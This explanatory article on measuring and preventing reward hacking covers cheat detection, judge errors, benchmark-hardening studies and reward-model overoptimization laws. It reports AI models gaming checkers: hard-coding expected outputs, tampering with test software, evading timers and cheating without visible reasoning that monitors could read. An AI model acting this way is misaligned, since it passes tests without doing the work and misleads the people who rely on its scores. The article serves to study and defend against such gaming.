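Suppose a cheating model earns the full reward if its reasoning is cut off anywhere after the first 10%, and nothing if it is cut off earlier. Its score is 0.9. An honest model that needs 90% of its reasoning to reach the answer scores 0.1. Wang and colleagues flag a response if it scores higher than the same model's average before training.

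The method was tested on small models trained on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one task, the prompt included the correct answer to a mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, so the cheating was hard to notice by reading the reasoning.

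Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with monitors, language models that read a model's reasoning and look for cheating. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if a detector flags every cheat and nothing else. For a model trained on mathematics problems with disguised answers, TRACE came close to 1.0 and the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. On programming tasks with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The models were small and the loopholes were simple and artificial, and they expect real loopholes to be subtler.

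They also tested loopholes that take more work to use. Instead of giving the answer 12 directly, the prompt might give 3 × 3 + 3, and other versions needed two or three steps of calculation. With the direct hint, the model reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each additional calculation delayed this, but every version ended with a reward close to 1. The calculations raised the exploit cost, but presumably not above the solve cost, since a few steps of arithmetic are easier than the problems themselves. A hint that took more work than the problem would have been a stronger test of whether cost decides the outcome.

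TRACE has a basic weakness as a measure of cost because it measures effort relative to the length of the response. A cheating model that needs 10% of a 5,000-token response uses 500 tokens, while an honest model that needs 90% of a 600-token response uses 540. Their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, although they need almost the same amount of reasoning. To estimate cost, the experimenter should report the number of tokens at which the reward first appears.

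Honest responses can also score high if a model keeps reasoning after it has found the answer, or if the question is easy to guess, as with multiple choice. The comparison with the untrained model fails if that model already cheats. TRACE will also miss a cheat that takes as much reasoning as an honest solution. Wang and colleagues expect that a model trained to keep its score low would learn to hide its cheating this way.

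Some models often show no reasoning for TRACE to truncate. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no visible reasoning in 87% of the runs in which it cheated, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In 40% of the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, its reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorized action. A monitor that reads the reasoning would miss such cheating, but TRACE might still detect it. Neither method works when the reasoning is missing.

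### What a cheat sells for

Schechter's suggestion of offering rewards for security flaws would work for checkers too. The owner of a checker could offer $100 for any submission that passes without doing the task, and raise the offer until someone claims it. If nobody claims $1,000 but somebody claims $2,000, the cheapest way of finding a cheat probably costs that person between those amounts.

The price is only a rough guide to the discovery cost. It has to be higher than the cost of one search to cover the risk that a searcher finds nothing or that someone else claims the reward first. An unclaimed reward may mean that the checker is strong or that few capable people have looked. Prices for flaws in ordinary software are even harder to interpret, because buyers pay for what the access is worth, and breaking into a phone is worth far more than passing a unit test.

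A reward also reflects the costs of whoever claims it, and that may be a person. For a model, the fees for running it are more informative. In one of their experiments, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker and cheaper model than Sol, read each checker's code and collect up to 15 successful cheats before making a single repair. The average bill was 24 cents per task, which would hardly persuade a human expert to start looking, although it excluded some of the model calls for judging and review.

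### When every attempt fails

When no attempt to cheat succeeds, the formula k/p gives an infinite exploit cost, but a longer search might have found a cheat. The experimenter can therefore calculate only a lower bound on the exploit cost.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%. With any larger p, a series of n failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

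p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 45 attacks per task when they collected cheats with Luna. If all 45 fail on some task, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attack is about 3/45, or 6.7% (the exact formula gives 6.4%). At or below that rate, a successful cheat takes at least 15 attacks on average. At 10 cents per attack, the exploit cost is at least $1.50. If an honest solution costs $8, the cost ratio is at least 0.19, so 45 failures would not rule out a cheat that costs about a fifth as much as honest work.

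More generally, if n attempts at k each all fail, the exploit cost is at least about n × k/3, a third of what the experimenter spent. Showing that a cheat costs at least $8 therefore takes $24 of failed attempts, or 240 attempts at 10 cents each. If the honest solution costs $8, showing that the cheat costs a hundred times as much takes $2,400 for that one task.

Small samples prove very little. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checkers built by AI agents and reports an experiment with deliberately flawed submissions. None of the five false proofs passed, nor did any of the 39 flaws planted in a translation step. If these had been random samples of what an attacker might try, the upper bounds on the pass rate would be 45% and 7.4%. In the same experiment, all seven meaningless tests passed at first, and none did after a repair. The formula doesn't apply to the result after the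 repair, because the repair was designed with those seven tests in mind.

The attempts also have to be independent. If a model keeps trying the same three ideas, 45 failures may provide little more evidence than three would, and three failures only rule out success rates above 63%.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for the attacker who made the attempts, with the information that attacker had. After Zeng and colleagues moved the KernelBench checker into a separate environment, Sol made 159 attempts to cheat it without help, and all of them failed, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at 1.9%. When Sol could read the checker's code, 96.9% of its attempts succeeded. A newer attacker can also find flaws in a checker with a good record. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models helped to find several flaws in the kernel of the proof checker Lean.

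Published results often lack the information needed to calculate such bounds. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, recommend reporting every attack success rate with the number of attempts and who judged them. They cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Deciding which passes were cheats

On ordinary tasks, someone has to decide which passes were cheats. Gabor and colleagues tested three ways of doing this automatically. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, together with the test cases and the program that runs them, and let the agents read and edit both. They then looked for cheats by running tests the agents hadn't seen, checking whether the test files had changed, and asking language models to judge the submitted code. Human reviewers examined the suspicious cases.

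The hidden tests made errors in both directions. On the 145 problems with clear instructions, six solutions by Anthropic's Claude Code passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. One was a clear cheat, two were honest attempts with mistakes, and three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, such as a program that handles small inputs properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones. Three other heuristic solutions passed all the hidden tests. EleutherAI had a similar problem when it ran each submission through a flawed checker and a secure one. It wanted to count submissions that passed only the flawed checker as cheats, but many were honest programs with bugs.

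Watching for changes to the test files worked less well. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test program in six cases, apparently to tidy up, and its solution was correct every time. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex cheated by writing expected answers into the solution. That doesn't change any test file, so this method would have missed all of their cheats.

Model judges did best. GPT-5 judged 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were cheats. It missed two cheats and wrongly flagged three other submissions. Four of these five errors involved problems with ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. But the reviewers looked mainly at submissions that at least one of the three methods had flagged, so these figures probably omit any cheat that all three missed.

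Judges have more difficulty with larger programs. Since every pass in ImpossibleBench is a cheat, Zhong and colleagues could measure what share of cheats a judge catches. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86 to 89% of the cheats on contest problems. On the larger programs in SWE-bench, Opus 4 caught 57 to 65% and Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50%. Some of the cheats that got through came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions.

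Even a small error rate matters when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite another evaluation, with more complex tasks, whose judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of cheats. If 20 of 1,000 runs were cheats, this judge would catch about 17 of them and flag about 45 honest runs. It would report a cheating rate of 6.2% instead of 2%, and the estimated cost of cheating would be about a third of its true value. If 750 of the 1,000 runs were cheats, the judge would report about 64% instead of 75%, and the estimated cost would be slightly too high.

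The choice of judge can also introduce bias. In the main experiments by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol judged every successful attack, including its own. However, people checked the judge's verdicts in the separate audit, starting with the first 49 tasks it marked as cheated, and found no false alarms.

Once the cheats are labeled, the experimenter still has to decide how to count them when estimating the solve cost. METR's two very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from this choice. Leaving out the cheated runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use, according to Transformer. Counting a cheat as a failure probably overstates the solve cost, since the model might have solved the task if it had kept working honestly.

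It can be simpler to remove the opportunity to cheat and rerun the task. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When models had internet access, a majority of nine model judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36% of the tasks for the three stronger models, mostly because the models had looked up the original source code. Because cheating was common and the judges were unreliable, the benchmark now blocks internet access by default.

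## Unit tests and other programs that grade results

Most of the checkers in those experiments were test programs. On Terminal Bench, the agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. When the agent stops, a script brings the tests into the container, runs them, reads which ones passed and writes a score to a file. The score is reliable only if the tests cover the whole task, nothing the agent left behind affects how they run or their reported results, and the agent couldn't find the expected results in advance.

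*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,632 successful cheats on command-line tasks into overlapping categories. About 62% were "hollow" programs that pass the tests but contain no real logic. About 15% involved reading the checker's code or an answer key, and 12% involved replacing system programs or libraries that the tests rely on. Thin tests, which let hollow programs pass, were by far the most common weakness, but the other two weaknesses can be more damaging because one cheat may work on many tasks.

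### Tests that cover too little

Tests that check too little become a bigger problem as programs grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests, each covering one feature, as often as they liked. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification requires all of these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. The paper measures the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

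Every model came close to full marks on the visible tests, but weaker models scored lower than stronger ones on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was larger. The 90th percentile of this gap, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

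The clearest cheat is a much larger version of the three-entry sorting table. OpenAI's Codex had to write a C compiler, and it produced a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever program scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler. The table was about a third as long as the compiler, which was only half finished.

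Few of the gaps come from deliberate cheats like this. On the database task, agents often wrote a separate routine for each feature, and the routines couldn't work together. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. This is better described as unfinished work than as cheating, so the gap overstates how much the agents cheated, but it does show how little work it can take to pass. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It had passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs but failed 17% of the hidden tests, mostly because it accepted invalid programs it should have rejected. The standard suite contains only valid programs.

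Adding tests had mixed results. When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. More tests help if the solver can do the work but had no reason to, and they change little if the work is too hard for it.

Longer searches didn't reliably help either. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix, agents tried to speed up programs for graphics processors. The gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use widened from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. (The costs of the main experiment are less informative than they look. Codex runs averaged about $51 in model fees and Claude Code runs about $3, but these averages mix honest runs with cheating ones.)

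### One flaw for a whole benchmark

A solver that cheats with stored answers needs a new table for each task, but a flaw in the software that runs the tests may let it cheat on all of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack to find such flaws. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark assigns scores, search for eight classes of flaw, and build a working cheat. The classes include poor isolation between solver and checker, answers that come with the task, loose text matching, excessive permissions, and trust in output that the solver can influence.

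BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its cheats reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. In eight of the ten, the main flaw let the solver interfere with the checker or the results it reads. In the other two, WebArena and MLE-Bench, the solver could access the answers. On SWE-bench, nine lines of code in a submission were enough to make the testing software report every test as passed.

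Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. A flaw that affects every task has a reuse cost close to zero. SWE-bench Verified, the version that BenchJack attacked, has 500 tasks, so a solver that uses the nine-line cheat on all of them spreads the discovery cost over 500 tasks. Real models have found shortcuts on SWE-bench too. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4%, but the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the project's history.

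After a coding agent patched each benchmark, the original cheats stopped working almost everywhere, but a fresh run of BenchJack found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench remained highly hackable. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' design, because a patch can't do much while the solver controls the environment in which the checker runs. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the hackable share below 10%, and on two of them BenchJack found no remaining hackable tasks.

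### An audit of 1,860 tasks

Other flaws each affect only one task. Zeng and colleagues audited 1,860 command-line tasks using three attacking models that couldn't read the checkers' code, and found cheats on 409 tasks, or 22%. Bercovich and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, report the same number of successful cheats but confirm only 331 hackable tasks, or 18%. Nearly all of the difference comes from Terminal Bench and related collections. For Terminal Bench 2.0, one paper lists 47 of the 89 tasks as hackable and the other lists 14, so the reported rate depends heavily on how strictly researchers confirm the cheats.

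The remaining tasks aren't necessarily safe. The audit made more than 40,000 attempts, or about 21 per task on average. If 21 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 13%.

Many of the hackable tasks could be cheated in several unrelated ways. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. Agents passed with fake software packages, a fake process, or a fake program that printed the three sizes. Blocking only one of these methods would have barely changed the cost of cheating.

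The three models also responded differently to the instruction to cheat. On the confirmed tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 2,146 times, and 48% of those passes were honest solutions, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus may often have found the honest solution easier, or it may have been less willing to follow the instruction, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

### Separation and repair

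Zeng and colleagues developed an automatic method of hardening checkers that begins by moving the checker out of the agent's container. Their software runs a known solution in a disposable copy of the container and records which files the solution creates or changes. When the agent has finished, the software copies only the agent's versions of those files into a clean container and runs the tests there. If the agent has replaced a system program, the replacement is normally not copied.

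The first version of the list of files is permissive, and the tests are no more thorough than before. The next stage therefore alternates between attacking the checker and repairing it. On Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna is both attacker and repairer, although the finished checkers have to withstand stronger models. In each round, the attacker reads the current checker's code and gets up to three attempts to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, the repairer studies the attack and proposes a change to the tests, the agent's container or the list of files.

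A proposed change has to pass three stages. A reviewing model rejects it if it weakens the tests or alters what counts as completing the task. The software then replays a set of honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a fresh solver has to complete the task from the original instructions, without seeing the checker's code or a reference solution. If the change fails any stage, the repairer receives the reasons and tries again. If it passes, the attacker targets the new checker in the next round. The process ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the attacker can no longer find a successful attack.

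One task asks for a program that classifies images. The repairer cut the list of files down to the expected outputs, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. But the fresh solver had split its program into two files, and the shorter list left one out, so its honest solution failed and the gate rejected the repair. The repairer then added the missing file and kept its other improvements.

In another task, fixing a program that shuts down worker processes, the easiest cheat changed from round to round. The first cheat wrote false shutdown messages to a log. Once the checker monitored the processes themselves, the attacker altered a worker so that it would shut down more easily. Later attacks used impostor processes and then replacement workers that imitated the tested behavior. The fourth repair ran the submission under a restricted account that couldn't modify the original workers. Claude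 Opus 5, which could read the checker's code, cheated successfully in all three attempts on the original checker and again after separation. After the repairs, all three of its attempts to cheat failed, and it still solved the task honestly every time.

### What hardening did to the cost ratio

The table compares Opus 5's results on the original 102 Terminal Bench tasks with its results after hardening. The figures in brackets are cost ratios, again assuming equal costs per attempt.

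| Checkers | Honest solve rate | Cheating without help | Cheating with known exploits | Cheating with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% (1.3) | 95.4% (0.98) | 99.3% (0.94) |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% (3.1) | 18.3% (5.2) | 96.1% (0.98) |
| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% (7.5) | 5.2% (17.5) | 63.1% (1.4) |

For an attacker without help, the cost ratio rises from 1.3 to 7.5. Known exploits become much less useful once the checker is separated, because they depend on tampering with software that the tests use. (Four of the eight exploits came from *How we broke top AI agent benchmarks*, an April 2026 post by members of the BenchJack team, and four from a report on the software that runs Terminal Bench.) Separation barely affects an attacker who has the checker's code, and after all the repairs this attack costs only 1.4 times as much as honest work.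 The other two models show the same pattern. After the repairs, the ratio for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.9 without help and 1.9 with the checker's code, and the ratio for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 9.6 without help and 2.0 with the code.

Much of a checker's protection against cheating depends on the solver not knowing how the checker works. That protection is weak in a public benchmark, because anyone can read the tests.

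The true ratios may differ, because Zeng and colleagues give prices for the hardening but not for the attacks or the honest attempts. At the final success rates, a checker-aware attack is cheaper than honest work if each attempt costs less than 69% of an honest one. For an attack without help, the threshold is 13%. Meeting the 69% threshold seems quite possible, since a cheat can skip most of the work, although reading a long test program also takes effort.

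The choice of tasks also affects the ratios. All 102 are tasks that Luna, a weaker model, could both solve and cheat on. This keeps Opus's honest solve rates above 90% and makes honest work look easy. On harder tasks with an honest solve rate of 40% and the same attack success rates, the final ratios would be 3.3 and 0.63 instead of 7.5 and 1.4. Harder tasks might also be harder to cheat on, which would offset some of this drop. Choosing hackable tasks, on the other hand, lowers the ratios, since cheating is presumably more difficult on the average task in the collection.

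The average ratio of 1.4 also combines two very different groups of tasks. When Opus had the checker's code, it still cheated successfully at least once in three attempts on 73 of the 102 hardened tasks (71.6%). About 88% of its attempts on those 73 succeeded, so if its honest solve rate on them was typical, the ratio there was barely above 1. It never succeeded on the other 29. The hardening seems to have stopped Opus from cheating on some tasks, at least within three attempts, and left the rest almost as easy to cheat on as before.

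### Which parts of the method matter

To find out which steps were responsible, Zeng and colleagues repeated the hardening with parts removed and had Opus attack the results.

| Method | Honest solve rate | Cheating without help | Cheating with the checker's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Luna can't read the checker's code | 93.8% | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| Repairs can't change the list of files | 93.8% | 24.2% | 86.6% |
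| No separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| No validation gates | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Luna is a much more useful attacker if it reads the code. When Luna did not read it, 15 rounds of repair lowered Opus's checker-aware success rate only from 96.1% to 91.2%. Separation matters most against known exploits, which still worked in 82.0% of attempts without separation, compared with 5.2% under the full method.

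The last row shows that removing the gates produced the checkers that were hardest to cheat, but a fifth of the honest solutions no longer passed. Someone who looked only at attack success rates would choose this version. For a checker-aware attacker, though, the cost ratio is 1.2, lower than the full method's 1.4, because the repairs raised the solve cost along with the exploit cost. Against an attacker without help the ratio is higher, at 9.5, but a checker that rejects so many honest solutions is of limited use. Most of the drop in the honest solve rate came early, with the rate already down to 74.8% after two rounds.

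The three gates overlap. Without the replay of stored solutions, the honest solve rate fell to 87.6%. Removing only the reviewer or only the fresh solver didn't lower that rate, but checker-aware attacks succeeded more often, in 66.3% of attempts without the reviewer and 73.2% without the fresh solver.

Repeated rounds had diminishing returns. The checker-aware success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 63.1% over the next 13. After the single repair that cost 24 cents per task, with the gates in place, Opus succeeded in 83.3% of checker-aware attempts. Comparing this with the full method isn't quite fair, because the full method cost $1.45 per task. That is still little for a checker that will score many attempts, although both figures leave out some costs.

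### Harder cases

The improvement was smaller on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. On 155 of these, Opus's cost ratio rose from 1.1 to 2.6 without help and from 0.96 to 1.2 with the checker's code. Gemini's honest solve rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. Generated tasks are attractive for training because they are plentiful, so this weaker result may matter more than the one for Terminal Bench.

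KernelBench's checker has to run each submitted program to time it, so a clean container can't keep the solver's code away from the checker. Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a process outside the submission. On 53 tasks, this cut Opus's success rate without help from 93.1% to 3.1%, and repairs by GPT-5.6 Terra, another weaker model, brought it to zero. When given the checker's code, Opus still succeeded in 81.1% of its attempts after all the repairs.

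In one KernelBench task, the program has to average the numbers in a large array. Early attacks tampered with the stored answers or copied them. After the repairer protected the stored answers, the attacker submitted a program that computed the average correctly during the correctness check but did almost nothing during the timed runs. The repairer then made the checker verify the result of every timed run. The attacker's next program computed the answer once and returned the stored copy each time, so the repairer supplied a new input for every run. This is the same defense as the random lists in the sorting example, but each input takes up about 8 gigabytes, so the computing resources needed for checking are no longer negligible.

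Terra then failed three times in a row, so the process classified the checker as robust. But Opus found another cheat, which moved the computation to the computer's main processor, where the timer didn't count it.

Opus could at first cheat without help on 295 tasks across the three collections. After hardening, it failed to cheat on 201 of them in all three attempts.

### How recent benchmarks protect their checkers

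Running the tests outside the agent's container is now a standard option. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) reports that Harbor, the software that runs Terminal Bench, can run the tests in the agent's container or in a separate one. Some benchmarks, such as the hardened version of the Reward Hacking Benchmark, keep the checker outside the agent's environment from the start. Terminal Bench's maintainers have adopted an earlier version of the attack-and-repair method to audit their tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that they also revised 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1 after a community review.

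*Who Grades the Agent?* cites an analysis that reaches much the same conclusion as the KernelBench results. Separation would close most of the routes to cheating in four of seven aspects of a benchmark's integrity, but routes remain whenever the checker runs submitted code. The paper's own remedy is to run that code under an account with few permissions inside the checker's container. All the tests for a task still share this container, so code that runs during one test might affect the next.

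*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming projects, gives the most detailed account of such defenses. (This Zeng is not the one who led the hardening study.) The checker rebuilds each program from its source code, runs it under a restricted account, and stops the agent's other processes before it calculates the score. It generates new inputs for speed tests. Where the official tests are public, it adds altered versions whose answers the agent can't have seen.

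Zeng, Liu and Lin developed many of these measures by attacking their own checkers. One submission read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 tests. Another stored its results and appeared to make an encryption function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. They tested every new defense against the attack that prompted it and against the reference solutions. The paper describes attacks that worked before the repairs but gives no success rate for attacks on the finished checkers, so nobody can calculate a cost ratio from it.

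That ratio would be worth knowing because the projects are very hard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed a whole project in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 projects were never completed by any model. If attempts cost the same, a cheat that worked on a whole project one time in five would cost less than honest work for the best model. On Terminal Bench, where the honest solve rate is above 90%, a cheat with the same success rate would cost more than four times as much as honest work. Builders of hard benchmarks therefore need stronger checkers than builders of easier ones to keep the same ratio.

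*sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, uses a model as its grader and gives the model test results as evidence. The system adds the grading rubric to the container only after the agent has finished. It takes the grade directly from the grader's output rather than from a file, which the agent might be able to alter. It also records signs of tampering, such as altered system software or a score file that existed before grading. These records help people find cheating afterward but don't prevent it.

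Some builders have changed what they measure. In *Incident-Arena* by Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), agents repair faults in running applications. After the agent stops, the checker sends new traffic to the application for three minutes and measures speed and errors. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent hasn't damaged data or exceeded its permissions. A simpler checker might look only for the right setting or an alarm that has stopped, and an agent can produce either without fixing the fault. An agent could still pass the fuller checks by some unforeseen trick, but repairing an application is often the easiest way to make it handle live traffic.

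Before release, Fu and colleagues also test each of their 20 tasks with two runs. A reference repair must succeed, and an agent that does nothing must fail. This would catch a checker that accepts an untouched system but not subtler cheats, so they also have agents try to game every task.

Companies that train models face the same problem at a much larger scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. At that scale, a cheat that occurs in one attempt in a million would be rewarded about a hundred times. The report lists a test for reward hacking by Gray Swan among the outside evaluations before release.

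## Reward models and language-model judges

A test program returns a pass or a fail, so we can ask whether the solver earned each pass. Summaries, essays and medical advice usually get a score on a scale instead. That score can rise partly because the answer is better and partly because it has more of a feature the scorer overvalues, and training tends to increase both the quality and the feature together.

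### How a reward model learns to score

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns the two numbers into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The trained model can then score answers that no person has read.

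The comparisons used to train a reward model cover only a small sample of the answers a model could write. If the longer answer was better in almost every comparison, the reward model learns to value length, but the data doesn't show when an answer is too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this example and reports that trained models wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

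Suppose readers and the reward model both give a 100-word first draft 5 out of 10. Adding two missing facts raises the readers' rating to 7 and the model's score to 8. Padding the answer to 400 words then raises the model's score to 10 but lowers the readers' rating to 6. The padded answer is still better than the first draft, so calling it either a cheat or honest work would be misleading. The reward model also gives a score rather than a pass or fail, so k/p can't be calculated unless someone picks a passing score. Researchers instead measure how true quality changes as a solver pushes the score up, and look for the point where quality stops rising with the score.

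### The overoptimization laws

Measuring true quality takes many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

The experiments used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising.

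To compare runs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model has moved from the starting model. For every answer the optimized model gives, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and average the results. If a model now always gives answers of a kind that it used to give 1% of the time, without changing their relative frequencies, the divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. The unit is called a nat. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score above its starting level followed these formulas:

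best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

Here a describes how quickly optimization improves the answers at first, and b how strongly the reward model's mistakes pull them down later. Both have to be estimated from data, separately for each method. (The second formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b × d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b × d. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

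For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n: KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 6.908 − 0.999, or 5.9 nats, so d is 2.4. The table shows the predicted gain for two imaginary reward models, both with a = 1.

| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Gain if b = 0.2 | Gain if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
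| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

Choosing from 1,000 answers is close to ideal with the better reward model. With the worse one, the gain peaks at about 43 answers, and sampling 60,000 loses four fifths of the possible gain.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also found that b shrinks smoothly as the reward model grows, so larger reward models tolerate more optimization. A larger solver didn't exploit the reward model any sooner, since solvers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence.

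That last result may not hold for current models. Gao and colleagues point out that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws might not hold for models that can. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, so the experiments leave out any mistakes that human raters make.

Developers can also stop a run partway, collect new comparisons on the model's current answers, and retrain the reward model, much as they would patch a test program after an attack. The formulas give an estimate of how much this helps. If a run covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score is b × d × ln k higher than with a single stage. At the distance where a single-stage run would peak, four stages would more than double the gain in gold score. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage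 and that the distances add up, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

### What kind of cost KL is

Gao and colleagues describe KL as "a resource to be spent". Under a given reward model and method, each step away from the starting model leaves less distance before the peak. But KL doesn't measure computation. With best-of-n, each additional nat multiplies the sampling by about 2.7, so choosing from 60,000 answers instead of 1,000 takes sixty times as much sampling but adds only 4.1 nats. After reinforcement learning, a model needs only one attempt per answer, however far it has moved.

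KL divergence also doesn't allow a fair comparison between methods. Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n at the same gold score. A model can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting quality or score, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal.

KL is more closely related to how rare a behavior was before training. If the starting model shows a behavior with probability q, a model that always shows it must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/q) from the starting model. In the earlier training example, one answer in 20 was a successful cheat and one in 1,000 was a correct solution. Always cheating would therefore take at least 3.0 nats, and always solving the task at least 6.9. If a developer limited training to 5 nats to prevent reward hacking, the model could still learn to cheat every time but couldn't learn to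 solve the task reliably. A KL limit helps if cheats are rarer than good answers in the starting model, but it can do harm if they are more common.

Developers often enforce such a limit by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although they warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

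### What later work changes

Some training methods learn directly from the comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A quadratic formula in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall seems more firmly established than the exact shape of either curve.

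The original laws also left open how far a developer can optimize with a given amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, and that fewer than about 2,000 were almost useless, but they found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, they prove that the average gain is at most

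σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)).

The data term reflects the limited number of relevant answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. A solver can't do better than pick the best of those, and the best of m random draws from a bell curve is only about σ × √(2 ln m) above average. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit.

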